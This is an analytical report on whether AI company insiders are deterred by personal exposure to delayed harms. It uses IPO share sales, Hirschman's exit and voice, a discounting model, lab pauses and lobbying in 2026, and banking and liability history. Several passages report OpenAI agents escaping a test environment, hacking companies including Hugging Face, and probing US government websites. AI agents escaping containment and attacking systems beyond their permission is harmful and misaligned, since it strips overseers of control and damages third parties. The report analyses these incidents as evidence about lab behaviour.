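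The shortage is good evidence that holders weren't desperate for cash, but weaker evidence of what they thought about AI's dangers. Many probably expected a public offering at a higher price, and the offering did value the company at $1.5 trillion. Staff had also been able to sell some shares earlier in the year. Someone who believed in gradual disempowerment would have had another reason to keep their shares, because a stake in a leading AI company might be their best protection if wages disappeared. Holders could therefore have been reluctant to sell whether or not they thought AI was safe.

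The founders' sale also looks more like financial caution than an attempt to get out before the price fell. In *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, Tangermann (2026) suggests that they foresaw trouble, though he admits that nobody can determine their motives. The shares first traded at $111.50 and closed at $81.91 on November 24, below the offer price. But on November 10, before the final price was known, the company had already announced how many shares the founders would sell. Novaknown calculates that each founder lost about $7 billion on paper between the first trade and the close on November 24. That is 25 times what each had received in cash, so anyone who had foreseen the fall would have tried to sell far more.

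By November 26, none of Anthropic's officers or directors had reported selling shares on the market, and one director, Chris Liddell, had bought about $5 million worth at the offer price. The lock-up limited what most of them could sell, but the non-founders could sell some shares on the first day. Their decision not to sell is slightly more informative than the lack of sales by the founders, who had no choice.

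Insiders also have ordinary reasons to sell. Any financial adviser would tell a person with 98% of their wealth in one company to diversify. Employees may want to buy a house or pay a tax bill, and others may want to give money away. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at the private price in October. According to the company's filing, the pledge is voluntary and revocable. Anthropic also matches donations by its staff, and Dina reports that this programme cost the company $2 billion in the third quarter.

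If the founders keep their pledge, they will also have less personal stake in the share price. A founder who gives away 80% of their shares bears only a fifth of any gain or loss. In the earlier algebra, the financial parts of $s$ and $r$ shrink by the same proportion, so the pledge alone shouldn't make a founder more reckless or more careful. It might still affect their decisions if they thought the good a richer charity would do justified going faster.

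The lock-up release dates in the coming months should give better evidence. If insiders sold as much as they were allowed to on every date, even at low prices, they would at least look eager to leave. Their next purchases would reveal more. An employee who moved the money into chip makers and data centres would still be investing in AI, while one who bought farmland abroad might be expecting something worse. The public will learn about some of the officers' sales but very little about what anyone does with the money.

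### What happens when critics leave first

Selling shares makes it easier to resign, and this could affect the people who remain. When an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can leave, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), or stay and complain, which he called voice. (In this report, exit also covers selling shares.) Hirschman showed that exit can weaken the pressure on an organisation to improve when the people who leave first are the ones who would have complained most effectively. Economists had tended to assume that exit disciplines organisations, since a firm that loses its customers has to improve or close.

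Hirschman started with the Nigerian railways, which ran badly despite competition from lorries for long-distance freight. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, and the state covered the lost revenue, so the managers were under little pressure to improve. He saw a similar problem in state schools. When the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, the state schools lose the people most likely to fight for improvements.

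An AI company could end up in the same position as the railways once AI can do a departing researcher's job. The departure would do the company little harm, and it would no longer have to argue with someone who objected to its plans.

A few departures can determine whether a project goes ahead. Suppose a project needs at least eight of a company's ten specialists, and three of them think it is too dangerous. If all three refuse to work on it, only seven remain and the project can't go ahead. Now suppose one of the three resigns a month earlier and the company hires someone who doesn't share their concerns. The other two can still refuse, but because the third resigned and was replaced, the company has the eight people it needs.

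Hirschman argued that complaints work better when the people making them could credibly leave, which is how OpenAI's staff won in 2023. Loyalty can help by keeping critics in place long enough to be heard, if managers don't take it for granted. He also warned that an organisation can tame its critics by giving them an accepted role. Colleagues listen politely to the official dissenter, feel they have considered the other side and carry on as before. An AI company could treat a safety team this way.

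Money makes both leaving and complaining easier. Early employees tend to have the most shares and often know the most about how the company works. A tender offer or an IPO lets them retire or start their own organisation, so the company may lose its best-informed critics first. But someone with $5 million can also risk being dismissed for refusing a task, or fight the kind of agreement that Kokotajlo refused to sign. Employees who stay for a while after selling may therefore object more forcefully than before.

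Insiders may have more reason to stay quiet while much of their wealth is still under lock-up. Suppose an Anthropic employee with $10 million in shares sells $1 million on the first day. If they then publish a warning that lowers the share price by 10%, they lose $900,000 on the rest. The loss would be the same if they resigned first, because the lock-up covers former employees too.

Hirschman also considered organisations whose products affect people who have left. A customer who stops buying a bad car no longer suffers from it, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in a country at war. He called such harms public evils, and thought that people who face them can't fully exit. This may lead them to stay too long. As the organisation gets worse, they become more convinced that their presence is preventing something even worse, so resigning gets harder the longer they wait. Hirschman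 had in mind the officials who disagreed with the Vietnam War but kept their posts. Safety researchers who think their company is becoming more reckless may reason the same way, and they may sometimes be right.

Hirschman thought that when nobody can escape the harm, leaving makes most sense as a protest, which means resigning publicly and then opposing the organisation from outside. By that standard, a researcher who leaves quietly with several million dollars has chosen the least effective option, because they are still exposed to whatever the company does and have given up their best means of changing it.

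Leaders with private refuges could weaken pressure for reform even if they stay at their companies. Hirschman noted that rulers in Latin America had long encouraged opponents to go into voluntary exile, which removed critics they would otherwise have had to silence. A founder who believes their family will be safe abroad may likewise put less effort into defending courts and elections at home. The public might then lose a powerful ally, as other people's children might when parents choose private schools for their own.

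## Does a personal cost that arrives late still deter?

Selling shares or buying an estate abroad protects an insider from only part of a later loss. The rest might still make them cautious, depending on how large and how far off it is, and how much of it they could prevent by stopping.

### A simple model

The model below is this report's own illustration, and it uses round numbers, not estimates. It describes a developer who cares only about what happens to them personally. This developer continues if

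$$G > \frac{m\,p\,(1-e)\,L}{(1+r)^T}.$$

Here $G$ is what they gain by continuing and $L$ is what they personally lose if things go badly. The probability of that loss is $p$ if every company continues, and $m$ is the share of that probability they would remove by stopping alone. Exit lets them escape a share $e$ of the loss. The loss arrives after $T$ years, and $r$ is the yearly discount rate, which measures how much less they care about a loss for each year it lies ahead. (In the earlier algebra, $L$ was the whole world's loss and $r$ was the fraction of it that a leader bears.)

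Suppose that $G = 1$, $L = 100$ and $p = 10\%$. The table adds one complication at a time.

| Situation | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping removes the whole risk; no exit, no delay | 10 | Stop |
| The loss is 10 years away, discounted at 5% a year | 6.1 | Stop |
| Stopping alone also removes only 20% of the risk | 1.2 | Stop |
| Exit also avoids half the loss | 0.6 | Continue |

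Delay alone therefore doesn't remove the deterrent. In this example it cuts the expected loss by 39%, compared with 50% for exit and 80% for other companies carrying on. A developer who could remove the whole risk would continue only if the loss were more than 47 years away, and one who could remove a fifth of it would continue if the loss were more than about 14 years away. Delay can still change the decision, because without it the expected loss in the last row would be 1, equal to the gain.

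Delay also gives people more time to sell shares or move, so a larger $T$ may raise $e$. Assuming they can avoid half the loss is probably too optimistic for gradual disempowerment, since cash offers little protection when people in general lose influence. But developers act on what they believe, so one who overrates their escape plan will act as if $e$ were high.

Charles Jones, the economist whose earlier model Barnett used, estimates some of these quantities in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He considers people who place no value on future generations. US government agencies value an average American's life at around $10 million, about 180 times that person's annual consumption. Jones's baseline is a 1% risk of extinction 10 years from now, with a discount rate of about 1%. At that rate, a 10-year delay would reduce the expected loss in the example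 above only from 10 to 9. Jones finds that even these selfish people should spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

That supports the shared-fate argument, but Jones's model has one representative person deciding for everybody, so it leaves out $m$. With the numbers in the last row of the table, a developer would stop only if they valued the loss at more than about 163 times the gain. If the loss is death and they value their life at 180 years' consumption, they would stop only if continuing were worth less than about 1.1 years' consumption to them. Few people at a leading AI company gain so little from their work. The loss might also be smaller than death, for instance if a founder lost control of the company but kept a fortune.

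### What one company achieves by stopping

The factor $m$ comes from Carl Shulman's reply to Barnett on the Effective Altruism Forum. Shulman thinks most company leaders who expect to build AGI would like a year or two for safety testing when they get close. Competition stops them from taking it, because a company slightly behind its rivals might go bankrupt while the leading company makes enormous profits. Each company then counts only the risk it adds. In Shulman's view, even leaders who put the chance of catastrophe above 10% think the benefits of AI outweigh the downsides, so he isn't claiming that they secretly want to ban it.

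Suppose five similar companies each contribute a fifth of a 10% risk. If one stops and the others carry on as before, the risk falls to 8%, so $m = 20\%$. The value of $m$ would be higher if the company's example persuaded a rival to slow down, and lower if rivals hired its researchers and sped up.

The deterrent effect could even be negative. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic's founders expected a careful company to make the whole industry safer because competitors would copy its practices. If they were right, stopping would raise the risk, so fear of a catastrophe would give Anthropic's leaders a reason to continue. Every company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can reason this way, but they can't all be right.

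Barnett accepted that competition pushes companies to take more risk, but he doubted that the effect was large enough to make the current pace much too fast for society. He argued that other pressures slow development, such as export controls and regulation, whose supporters get political credit while slower progress harms everybody. He also argued that a large share of AI's benefits and risks falls on developers themselves.

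The second reason is weaker than it looks because $m$ applies to shared benefits as well as shared dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he has survived cancer. A developer might hope that AI will save their own life, but a cure found by a rival would save them too. Only the extra chance of a cure that comes from their own company's work counts as a reason to continue.

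Suppose that the medical benefits of everyone continuing are worth 5 to the developer today, on top of a private gain of 1. If the developer's choice decided what the whole industry did, the total gain of 6 would be slightly less than the expected loss of 6.1. If their choice affects only a fifth of the medical benefits and a fifth of the expected loss, the gain is 2 and the loss is about 1.2, so they continue. As this share, $m$, approaches zero, so do the medical benefits and expected loss that depend on their choice, leaving only the money and status that a rival would otherwise get.

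Stopping is more attractive if rivals stop too. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) illustrates this with a two-player game. Each player who builds AI spends 1 unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players are ruined and lose 10 each. Otherwise, a player who built alone takes 10 from the other. If the rival builds, a player expects to lose 6 by building and 10 by holding back. If the rival holds back, the player expects to lose 1 by building and nothing by holding back. Each player therefore wants to do whatever the other does, and two players who trust each other can both stop.

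Whether a late personal harm still deters depends on how likely ruin is. With Grace's other numbers, trust is enough to stop the race only if the chance of ruin is above 45%, because below that a player would build even if the rival had stopped. A 10-year delay, discounted at 5% a year, would raise that threshold to about 56%. Delay can therefore mean that trust is no longer enough to stop the race and an enforced agreement is needed. Grace noted in 2022 that building dangerous AI might suit the people making the decisions "because the costs won't arrive for a while".

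In the first model, an agreement that stopped everyone would remove the whole risk. The developer in the last row of the table continues when deciding alone, because the expected loss is only 0.6. If the choice were between everyone continuing and everyone stopping, the expected loss from continuing would be 3.1. That developer would sign the agreement, and would give up less by signing than by stopping alone, since no rival could overtake them. The model therefore predicts that some companies will continue while asking for someone to slow all of them down.

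### People who react only to harm they feel

The calculation so far assumes that developers look ahead. Some people change course only when something hurts them, and delay matters far more for them. A 10-year delay reduces the expected loss from 10 to 6.1 for a developer who looks ahead, but a developer who reacts only to harm they feel gives a future loss no weight, even if it is certain and only a year away. If the loss arrives after the intervention window has closed, this developer becomes cautious too late to help anyone.

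Most people are probably somewhere in between. Someone who gives only a tenth of the deserved weight to a harm they haven't felt would count the 6.1 as about 0.6 and continue, even with no rivals and no exit.

Company leaders' statements about 2026 suggest that harm matters to them when they feel it. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman had written about the dangers of superhuman AI before he co-founded OpenAI, so the breach probably did more to make the danger feel real to him than to inform him of it.

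Amodei had two reasons for wanting to slow down. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident, which did little economic damage and hurt nobody. Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was acting on a forecast, but he needed an incident at a rival company to help convince him.

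Gradual disempowerment may never produce an incident like that. When a firm stops hiring graduates or a ministry starts relying on AI for legal advice, nothing happens to alarm a chief executive, who may see only rising sales. Leaders who act only after a shock could therefore respond fairly well to escaped agents but hardly at all to the slow loss of other people's influence.

### Why developers might discount their own deaths

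The website of *If Anyone Builds It* gives several reasons why people would build something that might kill them. Its examples include scientists and inventors who may have harmed themselves through their own work or beliefs. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded. Thomas Midgley insisted that leaded petrol was safe and gave himself lead poisoning. The statistician Ronald Fisher, whose work helped tobacco's defenders argue that smoking might not cause cancer, was a smoker who died of colon cancer.

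Fisher is the best comparison for a delayed harm because smoking takes decades to kill, although nobody knows whether it killed him. Valier's death is weaker evidence of how people treat dangers that are years away, because a rocket engine can explode the first time someone tests it.

The website's other explanations correspond roughly to the terms in the model. Some people underestimate $p$, because founders tend to be optimists and AI researchers have got used to levels of risk that other engineers would find intolerable. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%, whereas bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years. Elon Musk's explanation for joining the race is about $m$. He had been putting it off, but decided that it was "happening whether I do it or not".

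Other people don't count human extinction as much of a loss. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. A developer who thinks this way has a small $L$, so no amount of risk to humanity as a whole would deter them much. More commonly, according to the same account, people accept that AI could kill everyone but don't feel it. They can state a high probability of extinction without the grief or horror that people would normally feel if they expected their family to die.

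Another explanation is that people who found the danger unacceptable in 2015 didn't start AI companies, so the founders came from those who had persuaded themselves that things would probably be fine. This selection could defeat the deterrent even without a race. A founder who puts the risk at 1%, when others put it at 10%, would expect to lose only 0.6 after a 10-year delay, and would continue even if stopping removed the whole danger.

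These explanations are partly guesswork, as the website acknowledges, and they don't apply equally to everyone. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes." At least some developers now talk as though the danger included them, but their companies' behaviour is a better test of how much that fear matters.

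### Have companies lobbied to slow themselves down?

Barnett suggested such a test in May 2025. If companies wanted everyone to slow down but felt unable to do so alone, they should be lobbying for measures that would slow everyone, while moving as fast as they could until then. To Barnett's knowledge, they weren't lobbying for such measures, and he took this as a sign that they didn't want much slower progress.

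AI developers have since asked repeatedly for ways to slow development. In June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. OpenAI soon followed, and The Decoder reported that Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could slow development when needed. Altman told reporters in July that he had discussed the need for slower development with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*. In November, Amodei outlined legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people involved.

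In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, promised that the company would lobby for mandatory national safety rules and for international agreement on when development should slow or stop. Lehane also endorsed four Californian bills. Two concerned independent assessors and auditors of AI, one concerned children's use of chatbots, and one would make gene synthesis companies screen their orders. None would directly slow the development of more capable models. The legislature had already passed all four, and Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them.

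Other evidence suggests that OpenAI's lobbying was less supportive of regulation than its essays were. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that Lehane was considered a force behind Leading the Future, a political fundraising group that promotes policies friendly to the AI industry. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was its biggest donor. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused OpenAI in September of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. But Lehane listed the Massachusetts bill's audits among the measures OpenAI had supported. Both accounts could be true if the company supported audits in principle but fought over the details.

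Barnett asked about lobbying, so bills and donations should count as stronger evidence than essays. Companies have clearly asked for collective restraint, but there is much less evidence that they have spent money or political influence to get a binding limit. A company also risks little by asking for restraint if it expects a refusal. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

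The requests could also serve the companies' commercial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was in the lead and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company benefits if everyone slows down together, whether or not its leaders fear for their lives. That explains Amodei's position better than it explains the favourable responses from Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, argues that rules on the frontier would protect established companies from newcomers, which would explain all three positions. But Lehane wants the rules to apply only to the handful of companies building the most capable systems, so start-ups would be exempt unless they caught up.

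If companies sincerely ask to be slowed down but keep racing until somebody does it, they must see a gap between what is rational for one company and what is rational for everyone. This is a problem for Barnett's conclusion, because he argued that the two are close. But the companies would still be acting on the belief that the catastrophe would hit them too, since otherwise they would have little selfish reason to want a collective slowdown.

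### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has twice gone further than asking. In August 2026, it announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time it had paused parts of its AI development over safety. Altman said OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' capabilities were advancing faster than safety work. Its rivals didn't join the pause. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

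Another explanation is that OpenAI was following its own rules. It had decided that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its policy already required it to pause development at that point. Following such a rule still shows foresight, but on the part of the people who wrote it. Embarrassment may also have contributed, because the pause followed the Hugging Face breach, although OpenAI said that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the breach. The company was also rewriting the policy that had required the pause, so it may have more freedom to continue development next time.

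OpenAI's own later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates the second pause from September 20 to October 1, so it began five days before the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) instead reported that OpenAI halted training hours after the disclosure, which would make the pause look like a response to bad publicity. Even if the pause came first, OpenAI may still have expected criticism, since it already knew about the incidents.

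On September 28, OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar." *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The company therefore had a political reason to look responsible.

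A shortage of computing power is another possible motive. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that by September 11 demand for Astra had forced OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Altman was then discussing a joint safety pause with rival companies. A company that is short of computers loses less by pausing training, because it can use some of its training computers to serve customers. This might have reduced OpenAI's losses from the September pause, but it can't explain why OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra unless that model was unusually expensive to run.

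The pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 7% of a year. Suppose that continuing for a year is worth 1 to a developer, and that a pause loses them a share of that value proportional to its length. The developer in the last row of the table, who wouldn't stop for the year, would still pause for 25 days if doing so removed more than about 2% of the total risk. So a deterrent too weak to make a company stop may still make it pause. With rivals only months behind, though, the loss probably grows faster than the length of the pause.

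The dangers behind these pauses were also immediate. An escaped agent can bring lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers within weeks, so $T$ is close to zero and selling shares offers little protection to someone who still runs the company. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI responds to dangers of this kind, but much weaker evidence that it would give up revenue to prevent a loss of influence that might reach its leaders in 2045.

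### Proposals for shared limits

On November 30, Altman and Brockman came closer to the subject of gradual disempowerment in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that AI should increase people's power over their own lives, and that companies should therefore limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would rather never build it than give up human control to do so. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding. Leaders who believe this can't assume that solving alignment would make them safe.

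The proposal fits the model's prediction because it asks every leading company to accept limits together, but it also fits less flattering explanations. Altman and Brockman want the limits to loosen as confidence in safety grows, and the companies would presumably have a large say in when that happens. A company facing public anger and possible legislation might also propose its own limits to avoid stricter ones.

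OpenAI did make one sacrifice as part of its effort. Earlier in November, Pachocki had published the company's figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and suggested basing shared limits partly on it. He acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress, and a company that wanted only good publicity could have left them out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for publishing them "at a real cost to itself".

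Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's equivalent figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on perplexity. Perplexity measures a model after its first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. He argued that a limit based on perplexity would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

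The technical objection seems sound, although a cynic could read this as a rival delaying an agreement, or as each company preferring a measure that suits its own models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If that holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Kaplan also matched OpenAI's disclosure, which a company trying only to stall had no need to do.

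### Anthropic's dropped commitments

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that critics cited this decision in a November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. In his September essay, Amodei made the narrower promise that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, whatever its rivals did. But he wrote that limiting the pace of AI would require coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments.

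The race explains this well, because a company that fears a catastrophe might still refuse to promise a pause if pausing alone would remove little of the risk and send customers to rivals. OpenAI had made a similar exception in 2025, when it said in its revised framework that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*.

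But a company that cared only about profit would have dropped the commitments too. By the autumn, Anthropic had investors to reassure, and Mowshowitz thinks its share filing plays down the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Or its leaders may have become more confident that they could build AI safely. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

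These explanations predict different behaviour if an enforceable agreement becomes available. A company held back only by its rivals should sign it and accept a real loss of revenue, while one that was protecting its profits would find fault with the terms. The embedded evaluators could help tell the two kinds of company apart, because a company that intends to keep such an agreement has less to fear from people who can check its compliance.

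## What restrained insiders in other industries who could profit before the harm?

Bankers and chemical manufacturers have also profited from risks years before those risks caused harm. Their behavior, which economists have studied, is better evidence of how delayed harm affects decisions than a formula is. The comparison with AI is only partial, because the harm in these cases fell on shareholders, depositors and workers, and nobody lost political influence.

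### Bankers who sold before the crash

After the American investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, many commentators applied the shared-fate argument to the banks' executives. They assumed that the collapse had ruined the executives too, and concluded that the executives must have misjudged the risks, since they had no selfish reason to take too many.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, checked the assumption against the executives' filings with the US securities regulator. They followed five top executives at each bank from 2000 to 2008 and added up their bonuses and share sales, but not salaries, in 2009 dollars. They counted income as zero where information was missing, so the totals may be too low.

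| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net income from selling shares | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value of remaining holdings | $29 million | $0 |
| Total | $1,462 million | $1,014 million |
| Value of holdings in 2000 | $798 million | $601 million |
| Net gain | $664 million | $413 million |

Both executive teams came out well ahead, while anyone who held the banks' shares throughout lost most of their money. Neither bank took back any bonuses when the record profits they were based on turned into losses. Both banks generally made executives wait five years before selling the shares they received as pay, but this did little to stop long-serving executives from selling, because another award reached five years old every year.

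The chief executives' results were more mixed. James Cayne of Bear Stearns took out about $388 million, but his stake had already been worth $360 million in 2000, so he finished only $28 million ahead. The shares he still held at the end sold for $61 million, down from $963 million at their peak. Richard Fuld of Lehman finished about $222 million ahead despite a paper loss of $931 million. Both men took huge losses, but they were still rich after their banks failed because they had sold shares early.

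Bebchuk and colleagues don't think the executives saw the collapse coming, because they would then have sold all the shares they could. They argue that an executive can have a reason to accept too high a chance of disaster without expecting one soon. Suppose a strategy brings an executive an extra $10 million a year, with a 5% chance each year of destroying $100 million of their shares. The expected loss is $5 million a year, so the executive gains on average, even though the bank will more likely than not fail within 14 years. Bebchuk and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their figures whether such incentives changed anyone's decisions.

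Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, looked at a much wider group, the CEOs of 95 large US banks. At the end of 2006, the median CEO held shares and options worth more than eight times that year's pay. By the end of 2008, the average CEO had lost $31.5 million on shares, about half their value, and the median loss was $5.1 million. More than three-quarters reported no share sales. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also searched the filings for deals that would have protected the CEOs against a falling share price, and found none.

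The two studies seem to conflict partly because they start at different times. Someone who sold $200 million of shares in 2003 and lost $30 million in 2008 would show a net gain if the count began in 2000 and a loss if it began at the end of 2006. Starting in 2006 is better for judging whether bank chiefs foresaw the crash, which they apparently didn't, while starting in 2000 is better for judging what they stood to gain when they chose their strategies.

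Fahlenbrach and Stulz also found that banks did worse in the crisis if their CEOs had more to gain or lose from changes in the share price. When the amount a CEO would gain from a 1% rise in the share price was one standard deviation higher, shareholder returns were 9.6 percentage points lower. Large cash bonuses and stock options didn't predict worse results. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that CEOs with large stakes took risks they thought would benefit shareholders, but the risks turned out badly. The correlation counts against Barnett's claim that billions of dollars in equity make AI companies careful, though it doesn't prove that the stakes caused the risk-taking.

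Bhagat and Bolton (2011) point out that reforms of bankers' pay after the financial crisis were based on the assumption that pay had encouraged excessive risk-taking. If bankers took those risks because they failed to see the danger, changing their pay would have done little. Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for AI leaders, since several have publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, though they may still overlook a slower danger such as gradual disempowerment.

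Even if bank executives had been perfectly loyal to shareholders, that loyalty would not have extended to many of the crisis's victims, such as people who lost their jobs in the recession. Fahlenbrach and Stulz note earlier research suggesting that tying bankers' pay more closely to performance could make the whole financial system more fragile. An executive at an AI company could similarly serve shareholders well by helping to make other people's work worthless.

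### When the company can't pay

A company that harms outsiders may owe them compensation, which should give it a reason to be careful. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell described why this often fails. He calls a person or company "judgment proof" if it couldn't pay everything a court ordered it to pay.

Suppose a company spends $x$ on care, which lowers the probability $p(x)$ of an accident that would do damage $D$ to others. Society is best off if the company minimises

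$$x + p(x)D.$$

But a company with assets $y$ can't lose more than $y$. If $y$ is smaller than $D$ and the company simply wants to keep its expected costs down, it will instead minimise

$$x + p(x)y.$$

In one of Shavell's examples, an electricity company with $100 million in assets could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage. Suppose the possible damage is $10 billion and a $5 million safety system would cut the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. The system would reduce the expected damage to the public by $100 million but the company's expected loss by only $1 million, so the company wouldn't buy it, and it might also build a plant that shouldn't be built.

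Such a company also has little reason to buy insurance. In another of Shavell's examples, someone with $30,000 could cause $100,000 of harm. If they insured themselves fully, 70% of the premium would pay for losses they would never have had to cover. The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing if an accident happens. Even a company that couldn't pay for the whole accident may find it worth taking proper care to avoid liability.

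Even the largest AI companies would be judgment proof in gradual scenarios, because the harms would exceed what they could pay. American employees receive more than $15 trillion a year in pay and benefits. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its offer price. If it somehow owed all of those employees compensation for losing their jobs, its entire value would cover about five weeks of pay and benefits.

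### Hazards that take decades to appear

When harm is delayed, a company can more easily make itself judgment proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay the damages it owes. Workers who inhale a carcinogen may not fall ill for decades, so a company that expects their claims has years to move its assets out of reach. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) studies one way of doing this, handing the hazardous work to a small separate company with few assets.

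Ringleb and Wiggins used regressions to analyse the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980. Changes to liability rules in the early 1970s had made it more attractive to split off hazardous work, and they linked these changes to substantial shifts in how quickly small corporations entered risky industries. This evidence is indirect, since the number of new firms doesn't show why each one started. *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, by Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, found a similar pattern. Where workers' exposure to hazardous materials created a legal threat, large firms were more likely to leave stages of production to others, and small firms produced more. The two studies share an author, so they aren't fully independent.

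In a particularly blatant case described in *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999), Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone in 1973 to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the plant floor, and emissions sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The US Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth only $32 at the time and never paid.

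Liability still seems to have restrained polluters. Alberini and Austin compared toxic spills across US states from 1987 to 1995, when the number of states holding polluters liable even without negligence rose from 27 to 40. States with worse spills were more likely to adopt such laws, which at first hid the laws' effect. After Alberini and Austin accounted for this, the laws appeared to make spills less serious. They also found evidence that companies moved risky work to smaller firms, which gave them a way around the laws.

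Large companies have other ways to limit what they pay. Epstein's *Manville* describes how Manville, a major asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 to escape a flood of lawsuits, although its current business was profitable. *Environmental Spinoffs* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) examines parent companies that moved old environmental liabilities into new companies without enough money to meet them. *Death of Liability*, by the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, compares the liability system to a poker game in which players can hold back their chips and still win.

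An AI developer would struggle to move the training of its best models to a company worth $32, because training needs vast amounts of computing power. It could more easily leave risky uses to small customers. If a start-up with few assets rented a model and deployed thousands of agents that caused harm, the victims might find no one who was both liable and able to pay.

### Bankers who could lose their own homes

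Personal liability restrained some bankers in the nineteenth century. If a US national bank failed, its shareholders, including managers who owned shares, could lose their investment and owe up to the same amount again. A husband's creditors could take much of what his wife had brought into the marriage. Several states later passed laws protecting married women's property, so the households of bankers who married afterward had less to lose.

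In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran used these laws to study New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after such a law passed borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873–78. The effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most.

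This is the best evidence here that a personal loss years away can make people more careful. The laws concerned marriage, so legislators probably weren't responding to the risks that particular banks were taking. Bankers who married later may have differed in other ways, such as age, but those differences wouldn't easily explain why the effect grew with the amount of property the law protected.

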